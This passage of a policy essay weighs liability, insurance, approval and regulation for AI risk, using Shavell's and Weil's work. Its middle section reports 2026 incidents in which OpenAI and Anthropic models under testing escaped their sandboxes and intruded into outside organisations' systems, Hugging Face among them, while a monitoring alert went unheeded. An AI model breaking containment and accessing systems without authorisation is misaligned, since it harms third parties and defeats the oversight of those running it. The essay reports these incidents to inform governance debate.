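| Chance each year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Assets | $500 million | $50 billion |
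| Expected harm each year | $50,000 | $1 billion |
| Expected payment each year | $50,000 | $50 million |
| Value to the public of halving the risk | $25,000 | $500 million |
| Value to the firm of halving the risk | $25,000 | $25 million |

The hospital has as much reason to be careful as the public would want, but the developer has less. A precaution that halved the risk for $100 million a year would save the public $500 million a year but the developer only $25 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Its developer would go bankrupt, so it has no financial reason to care whether the harm is even greater.

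Larger firms have better incentives. If the developer had assets of $500 billion, its expected payment would be half the expected harm, although its shares would probably lose much of their value after a catastrophe. The problem is worst for small developers with dangerous models, and the revenue and spending tests in frontier laws exempt these developers.

Liability also deters less when injurers may never have to pay. A family knows which hospital treated the patient, even if it struggles to prove that the software caused the death. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which model the group used, or might find that somebody had altered a published one. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains the standard correction, which is to divide the damages by the probability that the injurer has to pay them. If only one victim in four succeeds, courts should award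 four times the harm. A hospital could pay $20 million for a $5 million harm, but a developer that can't pay $1 trillion has no more incentive to prevent harm when the award rises to $4 trillion.

Administrative cost somewhat favours liability in both cases, because courts act only when someone is hurt, while regulators need staff every year. Still, Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Preventing medical errors through inspection alone would also mean watching thousands of hospitals, whereas there are only a few leading AI developers. In the example above, regulation that cost the government and companies $200 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by a fifth.

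Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. This supports safety rules for models that could help cause mass casualties, but it doesn't show that regulators would write good ones. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that regulation, like liability, fails to reduce risk correctly, because the regulator doesn't know enough. In that model, using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

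### Intrusions during tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet, but the models reached it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the activity came mainly from an internal research model that the company had never intended to release.

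OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, and it later found a fourth case. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to misread evidence that the systems were real.

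A rule that applied only once a company sold a model, or a hospital or employer used it, would have covered none of these tests. However, existing law already addresses results of this kind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentional access to other people's computers without authorisation, and victims can sue for damage or loss. The Act applies to a model of any size, whether or not anyone has released it.

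The difficulty is intent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a provision covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They think a prosecutor could call it reckless to task a highly capable model with exploiting software flaws while its safeguards are off and it has even restricted internet access. But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage; the access must still be intentional, and OpenAI had tried to prevent its models from reaching anyone else's computers. They also cite *United States v. Morris*, in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers without further direction. Morris had deliberately released his program onto the network, so the precedent is less helpful against a company whose containment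 failed. As of August 2026, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion.

Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Parliament passed the country's computer misuse law in 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should be an offence. A negligence suit does not require proof of intent, but the victim must show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Legal experts say in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* that this could become easier to argue if such intrusions become more frequent.

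For harm of this size, two of Shavell's factors favour liability. OpenAI can presumably pay for the damage, and Hugging Face knows whom to sue. A lawsuit is less certain in Anthropic's case. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the first three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions. They could hardly have sued if Anthropic had not looked for the incidents and told them.

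The OpenAI case also complicates the assumption that developers know best. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI adds that one of its teams had observed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance.

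Frontier rules did no better. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the intrusion, because nobody died or was injured, the harm was not catastrophic, and the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The law's trigger covered OpenAI, but its reporting duty was too narrow. Legislators could extend that duty to serious escapes during tests, but a medical or transport regulator could not easily do the same, because the tests didn't involve medicine or transport.

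### Controls at the point of harm

Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe usually needs more than a model. A would-be bioterrorist needs biological material, and companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A power company can separate its control systems from the internet and fix known security flaws. These controls work whichever model an attacker uses, so they would help against someone who used Wren, the small distilled model that the American frontier laws miss, or no AI at all.

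Domain rules may still offer some protection against catastrophe. DNA synthesis is an industry with identifiable suppliers, so a domain rule could require them to screen orders. A security standard for water companies would also be a domain rule.

Screening depends on wide participation, because a malicious customer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Checking against a list of known pathogens may also miss a new design, and designing new pathogens is where a capable model could help most. Screening doesn't protect against chemical weapons. Each danger needs its own control, so there may be no control for an attack that nobody foresaw.

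The intrusions of 2026 suggest that potential victims vary in how well they can defend themselves. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, but two other organisations noticed nothing. Hugging Face is a technology company, and a small hospital or water utility may be more like the other two. A model can also attack many targets at once, while each target has to pay for its own defence.

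### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability can deal with catastrophic risk if courts act before a catastrophe happens. He was responding to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see lawsuits mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil would make AI developers strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Courts already treat blasting with explosives this way. He argues that ordinary negligence law only pushes companies to adopt known safety practices, while strict liability would also reward them for discovering better ones.

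He would then add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. In his example, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and the drug injures 100 of them. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

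0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million. The developer would pay for the risk it took while it still had money to pay.

American law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to award many times the actual harm. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. He thinks courts have the power to make both changes, but in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he considers legislation more likely, because they would be a lot to ask of common-law courts. Legislation would also let companies know the rules before the first case.

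The 0.2% figure is also hard to establish. If experts' estimates ranged from 0.02% to 2%, the award could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before an accident has revealed anything about the system. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation because it seems more precise.

Weil recognises that the frequency of near misses is a more serious problem. In his example, the developer bears the full cost of the risk only if the smaller accident is certain to occur and lead to a successful claim. If the chance of that is one in ten, Shavell's correction raises the award to $20 billion. At one in a hundred, the award becomes $200 billion, and a developer worth $50 billion is judgment-proof again. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that produce many survivable accidents first. Such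 accidents may precede a loss of control, but a terrorist who plans one large attack may not cause any beforehand.

The 2026 incidents are some evidence that warnings do occur, and OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot". But the public knows about Anthropic's cases because the company searched its records and published what it found. If each discovery could lead to a $2 billion award, developers would have a strong reason not to search. Weil acknowledges a related danger, that companies might eliminate small accidents without doing much about large ones. A duty to keep records and report incidents would help, but that is regulation in advance and would require a definition of which developers it covered.

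Leicht objects to strict liability on different grounds. Developers can't predict in detail what an autonomous agent will do, so he doubts they can reduce their liability much without withholding the agent from deployment. They also get no credit in court for the people their systems helped. Weil would subsidize those wider benefits and leave developers to bear the cost of the risks. That is reasonable in theory, but legislators may find it easier to pass the liability law than to fund the subsidies.

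### Compulsory insurance

Liability insurance could also help cover harm that a developer couldn't pay for with its own assets. Weil would require coverage that grows with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy the model unless it could buy a policy it could afford or raise enough money to insure itself. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check the work of developers who were too optimistic about safety.

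Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Shavell shows that this problem disappears if the insurer can observe the company's precautions and adjust the premium accordingly. An AI insurer would need access to security arrangements and test results that developers prefer to keep secret, and staff who could understand them. It would also have to set a premium for an event that has never happened.

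No plausible insurance policy would cover the whole loss. A developer with $50 billion in assets and $50 billion of insurance could pay only a tenth of a $1 trillion harm. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must carry insurance, but the law limits their liability, so the public bears the largest losses. Weil rejects this model for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not an arbitrarily capable AI system. He wants developers to keep as much of the extreme risk as possible.

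Weil's insurance requirement also brings back the problem of definition, because somebody must decide which capabilities are dangerous and how much coverage each level requires. He would extend the requirement to training, when capabilities can only be forecast and training compute is one of the few things anyone can measure.

### Continuous oversight and drug-style approval

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist who co-founded several AI and data companies, wants less emphasis on deciding in advance whether a model is safe. He argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that testers can't anticipate every task, tool and setting. He proposes an "AI Safety Management System", in which independent assessors would keep examining how deployed systems behave. Pre-release tests would remain as a minimum. Duties would grow with a system's impact and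 autonomy, and companies that disclosed and fixed problems in good faith would have some legal protection.

Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents, which supports Stoica's doubts about tests. The main weakness of large punitive awards is that they encourage companies to hide accidents, and the legal protection for disclosure that Stoica proposes would reduce that incentive. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm but the test went on, so continuous oversight needs someone with the authority and the duty to stop a system. It would also have to begin during development, whereas Stoica is mainly concerned with behaviour after deployment.

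Stoica's comparison of AI models with people is less persuasive. Governments restrict who may buy explosives or fly an aircraft, even though they don't imprison people for what they could do, and Stoica accepts basic qualifications for driving and medicine. Unlike a person, a model can also be copied thousands of times overnight.

Some advocates of frontier rules want regulators to approve models before release, as they do new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing and a regulator's power to veto the next step. The veto gives companies a reason to test more thoroughly. The system suits medicines because a drug is an identifiable substance developed by known companies, and researchers have decades of experience measuring harms such as liver damage.

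AI models meet these conditions less well, partly because the regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product. Testers may also fail to imagine the harm that matters. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI models can also cause harm before release, for example if someone steals one, whereas a failed drug generally sits harmlessly on a shelf. Approval at the point of sale would not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, since OpenAI never planned to sell the model mainly responsible. A regulator would have needed a veto over training or internal testing, a much greater power than the FDA's control over sales.

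Approval can also give more reassurance than it should. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later. Supervision on the scale of banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, would take years to build. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for frontier models. The largest training runs need so much computing power that cloud companies can probably detect them, and better tests may make approval more practical.

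### Whether domain rules are less intrusive

Samuel Hammond, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in 2024 that regulating uses of AI often has a far broader scope than regulating the technology, although many people who want to regulate uses see that as the lighter option. Mowshowitz agreed, and predicted that checking everyone's use of everything would end in paperwork and universal surveillance. He argued that a rule for developers puts the compliance work on the laboratory and leaves everyone else free.

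Dean Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that they had confused rules about uses with rules about conduct. A law against fraud doesn't require anyone to register a chatbot. This answers the surveillance charge well, but someone, apparently Hammond, pointed out in a reply beneath the article that it doesn't affect the case for using compute to select a few laboratories for oversight. Conduct law still applies to far more people, and a country can use it alongside compute-based oversight.

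A rule's burden also depends on more than the number of people it covers. Texas's HB 1709 would have required paperwork from employers across the state, while the law against murder covers everyone and takes up very little of most people's time. The burden on the public grows when a government wants to prevent a crime, because somebody then has to watch for it. This applies to frontier rules too, since developers who are legally responsible for stopping misuse will probably monitor what their customers ask. A rule that covers perhaps ten companies might therefore lead them to read the requests of a billion people.

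### Dividing the work

Several proposals combine the two approaches. By 2025, Ball himself was arguing that even well-designed rules about uses would not be enough. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes special oversight for the few companies that develop frontier systems, and would leave self-driving cars, robots and drones to existing law. Private bodies, which the government would license and supervise, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

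The public gives up little in this exchange when the harm is a catastrophe, because a bankrupt developer could not pay most of the damages anyway. It gives up more when the developer could afford to pay. If a criminal used a certified model to steal $200,000 from a pensioner, the pensioner might be able to sue only the criminal. A legislature could limit the liability protection to extreme losses, although developers would then have less reason to join.

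Leicht would go further and aim frontier policy at inputs, such as the companies that build models and the people who control computing power. He accepts that some preventable scams and job losses would follow, because he thinks political support for AI rules is limited and should go to the most serious risks. Existing laws against fraud and discrimination would presumably still apply, so his approach is easier to defend as a way of setting priorities than as a reason to neglect domain rules.

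Some harms would not fit a simple division that gives catastrophic risks to model or company rules and everyday harms to domain regulators. Suppose 2,000 hospitals use the same general-purpose model for 10 million consultations a day, and an update makes it give dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 consultations. That is 100 dangerous answers a day, but each hospital would see only about one every three weeks and might take it for an ordinary mistake. Even if hundreds of patients died, the fault would not meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is limited to weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control. A medical regulator could detect the pattern by pooling the hospitals' reports, but it would need the developer's help to correct the model.

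Neither side covers the Hugging Face intrusion either. It was too small to count as a catastrophe under California law, and no sector regulator would normally have examined OpenAI's tests. If legislators divide the work by the size of the harm, they will tend to miss small accidents that warn of larger ones. They could instead make developers report any serious unauthorised action by a model, however little damage it did, and send the report to whichever sector regulator might need it.

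Ball's line between software and physical products is clearer, but it can split one fault into two cases. If a frontier model steers a delivery robot into a pedestrian, the city can apply its injury limit to the operator. If the same defect then appears in the model's advice to a chemical plant, the frontier body would need to know about the robot. The city and the frontier body might have no reason to tell each other about their cases.

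Other harms build up too slowly for either side to notice. Leicht's example is smartphones and social media, which some researchers blame for a decline in teenagers' mental health. If they are right, the spread of many products caused the damage, not the release of any one. AI companions could have a similar effect even if each company's product passed every test and met every limit on injuries.
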